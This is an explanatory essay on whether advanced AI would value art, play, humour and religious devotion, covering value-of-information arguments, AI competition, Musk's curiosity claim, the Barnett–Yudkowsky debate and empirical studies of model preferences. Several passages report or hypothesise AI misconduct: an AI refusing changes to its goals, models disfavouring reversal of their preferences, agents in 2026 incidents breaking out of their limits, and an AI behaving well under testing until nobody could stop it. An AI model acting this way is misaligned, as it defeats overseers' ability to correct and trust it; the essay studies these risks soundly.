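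Whether improved people would still be devout may matter less than whether they would want to interfere with people who are. A woman who has lost her faith usually does not want her grandmother's church closed. If most improved people felt the same way, or if they continued to disagree, the AI would leave the churches alone. The proposal could therefore protect devotion even if no improved person practised it. But improved people might instead agree that religion is too harmful to leave alone. Extrapolation would also not restrain a rogue AI with its own aims.

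### The monk who repeats the same psalms

Some devotion also conflicts with the claim that people need novelty. The sixth-century Rule of Saint Benedict sets out which psalms monks should sing at each service. Most change from day to day, but the three at Compline, the last service before bed, are the same every night. A monk who enters at 25 and dies at 75 will have sung them about 18,000 times.

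Yudkowsky exempts caring about other people from boredom, because one lasting love can contain endless different thoughts and conversations. A monk's love of God might be similar, and many monks do say they keep finding new things in familiar psalms. Skytland and colleagues mention the Christian idea that repeated practices gradually shape what a person desires, so singing the same words may still change the singer.

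The harder case is a monk who notices nothing new in the psalms and does not mind. He sings them to praise God, and he doesn't think repetition makes the praise any worse. He resembles Peer, the character who is content carving table legs. But Peer's program gave him that passion at random, and he would have been just as happy carving chair legs, whereas the monk would be less happy singing to someone else. This difference matters less if there is no God, but the monk still chose his life, while Peer's was set by his program.

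Evagrius, a monk who lived in the Egyptian desert in the fourth century, described the listlessness that came over monks around midday and made the sun seem to stand still. He regarded this boredom as a temptation, and his main advice was to stay in one's cell and endure it. He thought a monk who gave in to it could lose what he had come to the desert for, whereas Yudkowsky thinks boredom with a repeated task is usually a good reason to find something new.

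The monk therefore seems to be an exception to the claim that every good life needs novelty, unless his life is going worse than he thinks. His example is weaker evidence about people in general, because most would soon leave a monastery. An AI guided by Fun Theory might try to improve his evenings by introducing new psalms, which would spoil Compline for him. If it respected his devotion, it would keep the service as it is and make sure that monks were free to leave, because some change their minds.

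## Would an AI need these values in order to be effective?

Many people have argued that an AI would need something like curiosity, play and a sense of beauty to be good at its work, though few would say the same about prayer. These traits do seem to help people. Curious children learn a lot by poking at things, and mathematicians use their sense of beauty to find new results. If a very capable AI needed the same traits, nobody would have to build them in, and even a rogue AI might value much of what people value.

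Some people argue that these traits evolved because they were useful, and that whatever made them useful, such as having to learn about an unfamiliar world, applies to any capable mind. They conclude that an AI without these traits would be bad at something important, so an AI capable enough to be dangerous will have them. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this argument in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. They say that people often go further and conclude that such an AI would care about humans and want a golden age of beauty and variety.

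Even if an AI needed these values to be effective, it wouldn't follow that it would preserve them in people. A curious AI could still leave people no time to pursue their own curiosity. The claim that these values evolved because they were useful is also more doubtful for some than for others, since music may be only a by-product of hearing. Curiosity is probably the most favourable case for the argument, and Yudkowsky and Soares begin with it.

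### Curiosity and the value of information

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a mind with no interest in learning would do badly, and might even die because of something it hadn't learned. But they argue that a mind can seek information without delighting in discovery. It can estimate how much a piece of information would help it, and seek the information when the benefit outweighs the time and effort required. Decision theorists call this benefit the value of information.

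Suppose an AI wants to make titanium cubes and has time to dig in only one place. A known deposit holds enough titanium for 100 cubes. A discoloured patch of ground nearby has a 10% chance of holding enough for 500 cubes and a 90% chance of holding enough for 20. Digging there would yield 0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 20 = 68 cubes on average, so without more information the AI should use the known deposit.

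A survey would show whether the patch holds the rich deposit. The AI would then dig there if it did and use the known deposit if not, for an average of 0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 100 = 140 cubes. The survey is therefore worth 40 cubes, and the AI should carry it out if it uses resources equivalent to 5 cubes. If the ground looked ordinary and the chance of a rich deposit were only 1%, the average would be 104 cubes and the survey would be worth only 4, so the AI should skip it.

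So the AI investigates odd ground and ignores ordinary ground, much as a curious person would, but without enjoying any of it. The two differ when the answer has no practical use. If the patch could hold enough for 90 cubes at most, no survey result would change where the AI dug, so it would have no reason to survey the patch, though a curious person might still want to know what was down there.

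One objection is that people often discover things whose use nobody could have predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that our sense of which oddities are worth investigating comes from evolution, which kept the instincts that proved useful. A mind could learn this from past cases instead. If one in every 1,000 oddities it had examined led to something worth 20,000 cubes, and the rest led to nothing, examining another would be worth about 20 cubes, even if the AI had no idea what it might find.

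They also doubt that human curiosity is especially good at leading people to useful knowledge. For a long time people were satisfied with the explanation that Thor caused lightning, and students often find the real explanation boring, although it is much more useful. Evolution has not had time to make people enjoy newer sciences such as meteorology, but an AI could change what it investigated as soon as a new science became important.

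But an AI with millions of things it could look at can't carefully estimate the value of each one, and a rough attraction to whatever is new might serve it better than calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for other methods, but think a superintelligence would most likely use pure calculation. They are more confident that it would not care about the human kind of curiosity, which distracts people with useless puzzles. This seems right, though any curiosity an AI did have might still resemble ours in some ways.

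### Why an AI that wants titanium cubes would refuse happiness

Explaining how good discovery feels would not persuade the cube-making AI to become curious, because the AI would judge the change by what it wants now. Suppose an engineer offers to change it so that it wants to be happy as well. It has enough resources for 1,000 cubes. It correctly predicts that after the change it would spend some of those resources on happiness, make only 600 cubes, and never want to change back. It refuses because 600 cubes are fewer than 1,000.

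People would refuse a similar offer. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an alien offering you a pill that would make you care about tiny titanium cubes above everything else. After taking it, you would beg to stay that way, but that gives you no reason to take it now, just as the prospect of becoming happy gives the AI no reason to accept the engineer's offer.

Even an AI that wanted to feel good would have no special reason to take pleasure in discovery. Yudkowsky and Soares compare adding that pleasure to taking a drug that makes people delighted whenever they open a car door. The drug wouldn't make anyone better at buying groceries, and someone addicted to it might stay in the car park, opening and closing the door. An AI able to choose its pleasures could instead make itself feel good all the time.

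The AI refuses the change only because it can work just as well without pleasure in discovery. If that pleasure helped it find enough ore to make 1,100 cubes, it would accept immediately. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the chess program Stockfish, which plays better than any human without feeling happy or sad. Skill therefore does not always require pleasure, but Stockfish never has to find out how the pieces move, and curiosity is useful mostly for finding out things like that.

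The example also concerns only an AI that lacks a value and considers adopting it. It doesn't tell us which values training will produce.

### Useful habits and their by-products

A defender of the hopeful argument can reply that people learn most of their behaviour, such as queuing and keeping accounts, and learn it because it works. Even having children may be partly learned in this way. The desire for sex is innate, but for most of history children also worked on the land and supported their parents in old age. If usefulness explains so much of what people do, it should be our first explanation for any human trait, and a trait that is useful to us will probably be useful to other minds. Anyone who thinks an AI would lack the trait would then have to explain why.

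The example of children can also support the opposite conclusion. As children became more expensive and less useful to their parents, people had fewer of them, and the average in South Korea is now below one per woman. An AI that played only because play was useful might likewise stop when play no longer taught it anything, as the cheesecake eater stopped trying new recipes. The hopeful argument holds only if the AI would keep playing even then.

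Many things people love may be by-products of something useful. People spend hours on video games with no prospect of earning money or attracting a partner, perhaps because the games engage whatever makes learning a skill rewarding. Learning skills is useful to almost any mind, but a mind could learn them without finding practice fun, and then it would have no reason to enjoy video games.

The usefulness of an ability such as exploring, planning or remembering is a good initial predictor of whether an AI will have it. Usefulness is a much worse predictor of whether the AI will enjoy music or jokes, because a different mind could do the same useful work but enjoy different things.

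### Play that has to pay for itself

AIs that loved play might lose out to AIs that did not. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that we can trust evolution to keep producing good things because it has done so in the past. He imagines a future in which minds run on computers and can copy themselves quickly. Some spend part of their time on things they find worthwhile, such as humour, games and art, while others put everything into work and reproduction. Unless something restrains the second group, it gradually takes over.

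Suppose some AIs never play and double their resources every year, while others spend a tenth of their resources on play and grow by 90% a year. If both groups start with the same amount, the playful AIs will have about 7% of the total after 50 years and less than 1% after 100.

Play could survive if it helped an AI to compete. Bostrom considers whether jokes, dancing and music could do this by displaying ability, as they may have helped people to find mates. But he doubts that this would preserve such activities for long, because advanced minds might find more efficient ways to prove their abilities, such as letting other minds inspect them. Displays can also be destructive. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom mentions the potlatches of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific coast of Canada, at which rival chiefs competed for status by destroying their own wealth.

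In Bostrom's other scenario, minds hand over tasks to specialised programs that do them more efficiently, until the economy consists of very intelligent machinery without anybody whose welfare matters. He thinks that avoiding such outcomes might require a singleton, a single decision-maker that could stop the hardest workers from outcompeting everyone else. However, the singleton would protect play only if it cared about play. A paperclip maximiser that had taken over the world would also be free from competition, but it would have no reason to preserve it.

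A shrinking share of resources does not necessarily mean less play. The playful AIs in the example have more to spend on play every year unless others take what they own or resources run out. In a talk about whether good values can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the danger from "locusts", which care only about growing and consuming as fast as possible. One commenter guessed that there was perhaps an 80% chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, and so estimated that ignoring the locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value. The commenter treated the future as safe whenever defenders have the advantage, but the estimate still shows that faster growth need not destroy everything else.

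### Whether competing AIs would make friends

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, takes a more hopeful view of competition. Plankton compete intensely for sunlight, yet no single species has replaced all the rest, partly because when one becomes very successful, others evolve to counter it. Humans also evolved through harsh competition, which gave them affection, play and curiosity. Millidge points out that many other animals have recognisable versions of these traits. Friends help one another when they are in trouble, and play and curiosity lead animals to explore. Competing AIs might develop similar traits.

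Game theory gives a simple example of when trust is beneficial. Suppose two AIs trade. If both are honest, each gains 3. If only one cheats, it gains 5 and its partner gains nothing, and if both cheat, each gains 1. In a single trade, an AI gains more by cheating, whatever the other does. But suppose they have a probability *p* of trading again after each trade, and each AI always cheats a partner that has cheated it before. Honesty then earns an average total of 3/(1 − *p*), while cheating from the start earns 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Honesty earns more whenever *p* is above one half.

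Millidge says that for cooperation to produce values like ours, the AIs must also have roughly equal power, a good memory for how others have behaved, and ways to communicate. He adds that their computing power must be limited, because he regards a rule such as "do not steal" as a shortcut for minds that can't work out each time whether stealing would benefit them.

AIs might not meet these conditions. One of them could become too powerful to need partners, although Millidge notes that being stronger than any other AI is very different from being stronger than all of them together. AIs that could read one another's thoughts might not have to guard against cheats, and so might not need many of the values that keep people honest. They might also merge instead of trading, or have enough computing power to work out exactly when betraying others would benefit them.

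One commenter on Millidge's *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* thinks an AI would not need to be superintelligent to abandon such shortcuts. As a child, the commenter learned to ask their parents for lifts, and dropped the habit almost as soon as it stopped being useful. They would also change the way they have walked for decades if someone put them in high heels. They think an AI that was friendly out of habit could turn on its friends just as easily. In their view, real friendship means caring about the friendship for its own sake, and an AI good enough at strategy could cooperate, explore or play when useful without caring about any of these for its own sake.

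This is a serious problem for Millidge's argument, though competition did somehow produce real friendship in humans. Evolution gave people feelings that they could not easily remove when betrayal would have benefited them. Competing AIs might develop equally persistent feelings, but if AIs could rewrite themselves, competition might favour those that removed these feelings. Another commenter doubts that the feelings would be much like ours, since social instincts can differ from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's.

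Even real friendship among AIs might not include people. In the trading example, honesty is advantageous because a cheated partner can retaliate, but people with nothing an AI needed could do little to punish it. Commenters pointed out that humans cooperate with one another and still treat other animals badly. They also noted that corporations can earn a reputation and keep agreements, yet a world of only corporations would be dead. Millidge accepts that cooperation among AIs need not involve humans and might not produce values we would think good.

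He suggests making as many AIs as possible care about people, so that they have a reason to join forces against any that do not. This could work, but developers would first have to give the AIs good values, and competition would only help to protect them.

### Whether a curious AI would keep people because they are interesting

Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, thinks an AI might want people around even if they had nothing to trade. According to Fortune (2023), he said a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity", and that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system were probably less interesting than people. The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity* reports that he made a similar case in early 2026, saying a maximally curious AI would be the safest kind.

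Musk may well be right about the asteroids, but an AI would have options besides people and asteroids. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would have more interesting uses for the matter and energy that people use. Suppose the AI rates an Earth with people at 100 and a bare Earth at 1. It might rate an Earth full of new minds, designed to be fascinating, at 1,000, and would then rather use the planet for them than for people.

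The AI might not need this planet to make new minds, because there is plenty of material elsewhere. Jupiter alone has more than 300 times the mass of Earth. The value of information also gives a curious AI a reason to wait, because if it killed everyone, it could never ask them anything it had forgotten to ask. These considerations make Musk's idea more plausible than it first looks, but they may only delay the loss. An AI could probably learn what it wanted from far fewer than eight billion people. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that, rather than keep people alive, it might preserve their brains or keep a digital record of how their atoms were arranged.

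An AI could also find people interesting without wanting them to live well, just as an entomologist can be fascinated by beetles and still pin them to a board. A curious AI might start a famine if it expected to learn more from people during one than during a good harvest. It would have little reason to protect the monk at Compline, since it would learn almost nothing from hearing him sing the same psalms for the thousandth time.

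Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk does not seem very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. This is a critic's interpretation, but if it is right, Musk would count some futures without people as successes.

Musk also wants AI to seek the truth, and what it learns might change its values. Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* says that followers of David Hume think learning more about the world need not change a person's basic desires, while followers of Immanuel Kant expect the desires of rational beings to converge. It suggests that this convergence could happen because every rational agent wants knowledge, which helps with any goal. In trying to understand the universe completely, superintelligences might discover a God or a cosmic purpose and willingly give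 up their old aims to serve it.

If superintelligences found a purpose in the universe, people might have no place in it. Even superintelligences that developers had made friendly could then decide, somewhat reluctantly, that humans did not matter. If they found no such purpose, they would have learned a great deal about the universe but gained no new reason to care about art or play.

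## Would an AI learn these values from human writing?

An AI might learn to love games from its training data even if it had no use for them and no objective reason to care about them. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing, which includes love songs, chess columns, psalms and arguments about whether a joke went too far. A model can't predict such text well without learning a good deal about why people care about these things. Optimists argue that it may come to care about them too.

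The paperclip maximiser and the AI that wants titanium cubes have no such history. Yudkowsky and Soares claim, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI would not grow to care about things like novelty or humour unless it started with some seed of care for them. Human writing is the most obvious source of such a seed.

### The Thursday card game

In a hypothetical case, an AI manages bookings for a village hall where a dozen pensioners play cards every Thursday afternoon. When asked why the game matters, it gives an excellent answer about company, habit and the pleasure of beating the same opponent again. The hall committee tells it to protect the game, so it turns down a yoga teacher who wants the slot. Years later, the committee has dissolved, nobody can overrule the AI, and it could fill the room with computers. Would it still keep Thursday afternoons free?

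Describing a value, acting on it when asked, and keeping to it when powerful and unsupervised are different things, though people often treat them as one ability. A gardener who dislikes roses can explain how to prune them and will prune them well while someone pays him, but he may neglect them once nobody is paying.

Current models describe most of the values in this report very well, but they are less reliable at acting on them when asked. In the tests of humour and religious advice, they often misjudged which joke a person would pick, and they advised believers much better once a line in the prompt mentioned the person's faith. Nobody has tested whether an AI would keep to these values with great power and no supervision, because no AI has yet been in that position.

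### Barnett's case for optimism

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI risk, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that OpenAI's GPT-4 should have made Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute less worried. In his reading, they had expected it to be difficult to specify a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can and, separately, to make an AI care about what the function recommends.

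Yudkowsky illustrated the first difficulty with a story about a wish. Someone wants their mother out of a burning building and wishes for her to be further from its centre. A genie grants the wish by throwing her out, because the person didn't specify that she should be alive and unhurt. Barnett points out that GPT-4 generally does what people intend, even when their words leave something out, and that it gives reasonable answers to ethical questions.

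Barnett puts most weight on GPT-4 openly telling people its judgements, because an AI could understand what people value and still lie about it or say nothing. He thought GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person, and that its successors could provide an adequate function for doing so. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about what people value.

His argument largely solves the problem with philosophers' lists. If a programmer gave a current model Frankena's list of intrinsic goods and asked what the "etc." might cover, its answer would probably include jokes and card games.

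However, an average person's judgement may not be good enough if a powerful AI searches for whatever that judgement rates highest. A face detector trained on photographs learns about noses and eyebrows without anyone listing them, but the image it scores highest out of all possible images may not look like a face at all. Similarly, an AI that searched possible futures for the one a language model rated highest might find one that only sounds good in a description.

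Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand judgement better than a human's, since Yudkowsky's story was about capturing the judgements an ordinary person would make. That is a fair reading, but the problem with the search would arise even if the judge were an ordinary person.

### Whether understanding was ever the hard part

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting a particular thing into an AI's preferences. Human values are complicated, so there is more to get in and more that can go wrong. He compared progress in AI's understanding of human values to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need bearings, but having good ones is no reason to expect that anyone will build it.

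Some of this dispute is about who said what years ago, which Barnett himself thinks matters much less than the current arguments. The more important disagreement is over whether a model that can state human values makes it easier to build an AI that pursues them. One reader summarised the case that it does by saying that if a model can already judge outcomes, an AI's aims need only contain a short instruction to ask the model what is good. A critic answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it would make an AI safe.

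Other readers thought the comparison unfair. A stranger on the telephone is slow, knows nothing about the situation and could not follow a superintelligence's plans, whereas a language model built into the AI could follow its reasoning at every step. This seems to be a real advantage. But the AI would still have to want to do what the model recommends, and Yudkowsky thought this was the hard part.

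Better understanding might not even make the right aim more likely. Suppose an AI would get equally good marks in training whether it aimed to promote what people value or to get good marks. Suppose also that, for an AI that already knows a lot about the world, the first aim takes 40 bits to specify and the second takes 30. If each extra bit halves the chance that training produces an aim, the AI is about 1,000 times (2¹⁰) as likely to end up wanting good marks. A more knowledgeable AI might need only 25 bits for the first aim and 15 for the second, but the odds would be the same.

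These numbers are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, and human values might be the simpler aim. The calculation shows only that an AI can find human values easier to understand without becoming more likely to adopt them.

### Models that learn similar concepts

Yudkowsky once suggested that two AI designs might differ more than a person differs from a petunia. Pressman, who expects AI successors to feel something like boredom, thinks the evidence now suggests that AIs are more alike than that. Large models trained separately seem to learn similar internal representations of the world, and researchers can translate between two models' representations without any matched examples.

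Pressman also cites research on images that fool classifiers. Adding a little noise to a photograph of an apple can make a classifier label it a dog, and some people concluded that the classifier's concept of an apple was nothing like ours. But researchers have since trained systems that are harder to fool, and altering a handwritten digit enough to fool one of these makes it visibly start to look like a different number.

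If AI systems learn roughly the same concept of play as people do, an AI told to protect play would be more likely to protect the right thing. It might recognise a child's tea party as play even though it has no score and hardly any rules.

But Pressman concedes that models can agree about the world and still have different goals, just as a burglar and a night watchman can agree about the layout of a building. He still thinks it very unlikely that the first highly capable AIs will be paperclip maximisers, partly because of newer training methods. He began to doubt the idea when he learned of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to judge and revise its own answers using written principles.

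### Training for results

After a model has learned to predict text, companies train it further by rewarding it for answers that people like and for completing tasks, such as fixing software. In this stage, called reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts. Behaviour that earns a reward becomes more common, even if no one has recommended it in writing.

Suppose the developers of the village hall AI train it by rewarding it for rental income. It may have read thousands of affectionate descriptions of card games, but each time it finds a polite excuse to move the pensioners and let the room to someone who pays more, the training makes it more likely to do so again. After this training, it might still describe the value of the Thursday game as warmly as before.

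Human writing also expresses many conflicting values. Some of it comes from misers, bullies and people who think games are a waste of time, and a model has to predict what they write too. It can do this without sharing their values, just as a novelist can write a convincing gambler without ever placing a bet. Later training strongly influences which of these attitudes a model expresses as its own, so developers can encourage the better ones, but they can also encourage bad ones by accident.

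Chance may also play a part. An OpenAI employee has said that repeating reinforcement learning on the same data with a different random seed (the number that sets the random choices made in training) gives a model a slightly different personality. One reader of Pressman's essay offered this as evidence against convergence. Another replied that reinforcement learning is known for getting stuck on whatever solution it happens to find, while training on a huge body of text gives much more consistent results. Both could be right, in which case models would agree about what a game is but differ, partly by chance, in how much they value games.

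The 2026 incidents in which autonomous agents broke out of their limits suggest that training for results can produce systems that put completing a task ahead of their developers' restrictions.

### What models choose when they have to choose

If models had only a jumble of opinions copied from different writers, their choices should often contradict one another. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this with 23 models and 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two descriptions at a time and asked which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also swapped the order, in case a model favoured whichever came first.

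They then looked for a set of numbers, or utilities, that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for inconsistency. The probability that the AI chooses *x* over *y* is

Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if a concert has an average utility of 2, a parrot has 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the AI will choose the concert about 84% of the time.

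The larger models' choices fitted this pattern better. They were also seldom circular, as when someone prefers a concert to a parrot, a parrot to a picnic and a picnic to a concert. Random choices would be circular for a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models' choices were circular for less than 1%. Larger models' utilities were also more similar to one another's, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping training data.

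This supports Pressman's argument, because it suggests that models grow more alike in their preferences as well as in their concepts. But the models also had some preferences that hardly anyone would want in an AI. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives, and its own well-being above a middle-class American's. Few of the people who wrote its training data can have held either view. The forced choices may exaggerate such oddities, but a model can evidently learn from human writing and still give answers that few humans would give.

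The detailed case studies covered politics, the value of lives, money now or later, power, and changes to a model's own values, but not art, play, humour or worship. Another of the experiments would be easy to adapt to these. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios in which each of two starting situations could lead to either of two endings, with different probabilities. The larger the model, the more its rating of a starting situation depended on where that situation was likely to lead, as if the model valued it as a means. A similar test could ask a model to rate a weekly card game that improves the players' health, and then the same game with no effect on anyone's health or mood. If the rating fell to nothing, the model would seem to value the game only as a means.

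The study also has some bearing on whether an AI would keep its values. Larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their strong preferences had been reversed. This tendency would be welcome in an AI that had learned to value play, but not in one that had learned to value rental income. Mazeika and colleagues add that the results do not show today's models actively resisting such changes.

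It is harder to tell whether these are the models' own preferences. Mazeika and colleagues could predict a large model's choices quite accurately from its internal activity, so the choices reflect something inside it. But a model that only worked out what a thoughtful person would choose might contain the same information. Equally, one reader of Barnett's essay argued that nobody has good grounds to be confident that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and has none itself. The evidence so far seems compatible with either view.

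### Values in ordinary conversations

People mostly use chatbots for work, and seldom ask them to choose between things that people value for their own sake. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied conversations that users had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of February 2025. They started with 700,000 conversations and kept the 308,210 in which the answers depended on judgement as well as facts. A Claude model then labelled the values expressed in Claude's answers in each conversation. Human reviewers who checked 80 conversations agreed with almost all of the labels.

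The study found 3,307 different values, but a few were far more common than the rest. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of conversations and professionalism in 22.9%, followed by transparency, clarity and thoroughness. Personal values, a broad group that includes artistic expression, spiritual fulfilment and pleasure, made up 11.1% of all the values recorded. Even when writing fiction, Claude expressed professionalism most often, though an older model, Claude 3 Opus, most often expressed authenticity.

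These results describe how Claude does its job, so it is hard to infer from them what Claude values for its own sake. Huang and colleagues note that when a user asks for a prayer, religious devotion clearly guides what Claude writes, but they doubt this shows that Claude holds the value. Claude also tends to echo people. It expressed the same value as the user about 20% of the time when it supported the user's values, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted them. A playful answer may therefore reflect the user's values more than Claude's.

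Huang and colleagues suggest that a model's values are easiest to see when it resists a request. In these cases Claude mostly appealed to ethical principles, such as preventing harm. This is little evidence about whether Claude values play or beauty, because few requests to a chatbot threaten either.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report published with the model in May 2025, says that the model favoured creative, philosophical and helpful interactions in tests of its preferences and avoided harmful ones. When researchers let two copies of it talk freely, the conversations tended to turn to consciousness, then to gratitude and spiritual themes. This is weak evidence of religious devotion, because AI systems left to respond to each other may drift towards a subject without valuing it. Two image systems, for example, drifted towards stormy lighthouses. Both the system card and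 *Values in the Wild* describe models that companies have since replaced, so newer models may have different tendencies.

### Questionnaires designed for people

Several research groups have applied Schwartz's theory of ten basic values to language models. The three values most relevant here are hedonism, tradition and stimulation. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) defines stimulation as valuing excitement, novelty and challenge, so a high score might seem to show that a model wants the sort of future Yudkowsky describes.

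Huang and colleagues doubt that such scores mean much. People who rate pleasure highly have presumably experienced it, and their answers have some connection to how they spend their time. A model may lack both the experience and the connection, and the researchers think its hedonism score is unlikely to help anyone understand its behaviour.

The word "intrinsic" can also mislead. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* uses it for values that a model expresses by default, as opposed to those it expresses because someone has told it to. A model could express a value by default without valuing that thing for its own sake.

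Sorting questions into Schwartz's categories is also difficult. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), five language models labelled each question in the World Values Survey, a large international survey, with the values it involves. All five gave the labels stimulation and conformity to a question about how important friends are in one's life. Most people would probably think first of benevolence towards those close to them. The study treats unanimous labels as the most reliable, but language models can share a mistake. When choosing the funniest card, models agreed with one another more often than with people.

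### Whether stated preferences predict conduct

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether models' forced choices matched what they said when they could answer freely. In one question, the model had to say which painting it would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. In just over 60% of cases, the largest models named the option to which they had given the highest utility. This is far better than chance if there were many paintings to choose from. But in the other cases, just under 40%, a model's preferences failed to predict even what it said, and the test didn't measure what it would do in a real fire.

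*Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) describes a broader test. Researchers give a model particular values, measure them with a 40-item Schwartz questionnaire, and check whether its answers about behaviour change to match. These include how likely it would be to donate to various causes, how often it does certain everyday things, and its choices in a game that trades its own gain against a charity's. The test can show whether a model plays a consistent character. But a chatbot has no savings to give away and no everyday life to report on, so its answers are mostly further statements about itself rather than evidence of how it behaves.

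Researchers could test whether an AI acts on these values by giving it a goal that conflicts with them. They could put it in charge of a simulated village hall with a hundred bookings, including a pensioners' Thursday card game, and give it a target for rental income but no instructions about the game. They could then have a customer offer £50 for the slot, then £500, and record which offer, if either, led the AI to move the pensioners and whether it looked for another room first. Repeating the test with a dentist's waiting list in place of the card game would show whether the AI cared about play in particular or was just reluctant to cancel things.

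Even a good result would not be conclusive, because researchers could still switch the AI off and a capable AI might guess that it was being tested. If it cared only about rental income, it would have a reason to leave the card players alone until nobody could stop it.

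## How much is lost if some of these values are missing

An AI that learned its values from human writing might learn nearly all human values but miss one. If it protected music, friendship and card games but didn't value humour, people would lose something they love, though most would still want to live in its world. Some omissions might be much worse, and Yudkowsky thinks that leaving out a single value can make a whole future worthless.

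### Three minds that each lack one value

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail, including the standards by which people revise their morals. He supports this by imagining three minds that each have almost every human value.

A mind that had every human value but never got bored would find the best experience it could have and replay it forever. An AI could easily turn out like this, since it can explore efficiently without wanting novelty for its own sake.

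Yudkowsky also imagines a mind that wants the feelings people enjoy most but does not care whether they reflect anything real. It feels that it has made a great discovery, met the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. Even its sense of constant novelty is false. He thinks this mind would have made a good future if it had also wanted real discoveries and real friends.

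The remaining mind places no value on conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody enjoys. Yudkowsky is less sure about this case, because consciousness still confuses him and he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible. If it is, he thinks a universe with nobody to experience it might as well not exist.

In the essay, Yudkowsky claims that losing any one of several values would ruin everything, but he says explicitly that not every loss would.

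His examples also depend on tastes that some people do not share. Carlsmith has friends who would accept a universe that repeated one perfect experience, or one in which people had perfect experiences inside machines. By Yudkowsky's standard, these friends would ruin the future if they had the power to shape it. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, thought that if our successors felt joy overall, it should not matter whether the joy came from anything we would recognise as art. Another reader replied that joy only measures what is good. This reader compared joy to a finger pointing towards play, learning and friendship, and filling the universe with bliss to building a quadrillion fingers. A hedonist would deny that joy points to anything beyond itself, so the comparison is unlikely to change many minds.

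### Where art, play, humour and devotion stand

At the end of *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky says he would want the future to contain conscious beings who learn, discover things, choose freely, and have varied, enjoyable experiences that involve more than inner feelings. *In Praise of Boredom* gives a shorter list, with only sympathy, boredom and consciousness. He calls making any such list a fool's errand because people are so complicated, but suggests we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just these three qualities.

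Neither list names art, play, humour or worship. Yudkowsky may expect some of them to follow from the values the lists do name. He suggests that if aliens got bored as we do, their art would seem good to us by standards we could recognise, though it would be unlike any art we had seen. Games might follow too, since conscious beings who wanted novelty and liked one another's company would probably invent some. Humour and devotion seem less certain, because a species could be kind and curious without finding anything funny or sacred.

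Many people already live well without one of these four values. Some cannot enjoy music, many worship nothing, and a man with no sense of humour may be an excellent botanist and a loving father. But these cases probably understate what a civilisation would lose, because the botanist's daughter can still find other people to joke with, and she couldn't if humour had disappeared everywhere.

The four also depend on the items in Yudkowsky's lists much more than those items depend on them. If nobody were conscious, nobody would enjoy a painting or a joke. If nobody cared what was real, a worshipper would be content with any convincing feeling of God's presence. But if jokes disappeared, people could paint, play chess and pray much as before.

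### Adding and multiplying

How bad it is to lose a value depends on how we combine values into a total. In the budget example, people start with 25 units each of comfort, art, play and devotion. One method is to add the square roots of the levels, which allows for diminishing returns. The total is then 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 20. An AI that counts only comfort and art changes the levels to 50, 50, 0 and 0, so the total falls to about 14.1.

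Another way is to multiply the four levels. The product starts at 390,625, and the same AI reduces it to zero, because anything multiplied by zero is zero.

| The AI's aims | Sum of square roots | Product, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20.0 | 100% |
| Counts only comfort and art | 14.1 | 0% |
| Counts all four at constant rates, comfort 10% too high | 10.0 | 0% |
| Counts all four with diminishing returns, devotion at a tenth | 18.8 | 28% |

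Adding the values together fits the humourless botanist, whose life is missing something but is still mostly good. It also suits goods that people can enjoy separately, since a concert is no worse if there is no chess club nearby. Multiplying the values implies that a world of comfortable painters who never play or worship is exactly as bad as a dead planet, which hardly anyone believes.

Multiplying also makes the total depend too much on how finely values are divided. If football and card games counted as separate values, losing football alone would bring the total to zero. Dividing them also changes the sum of square roots, by giving play more weight, but losing football would then remove only football's share of the total.

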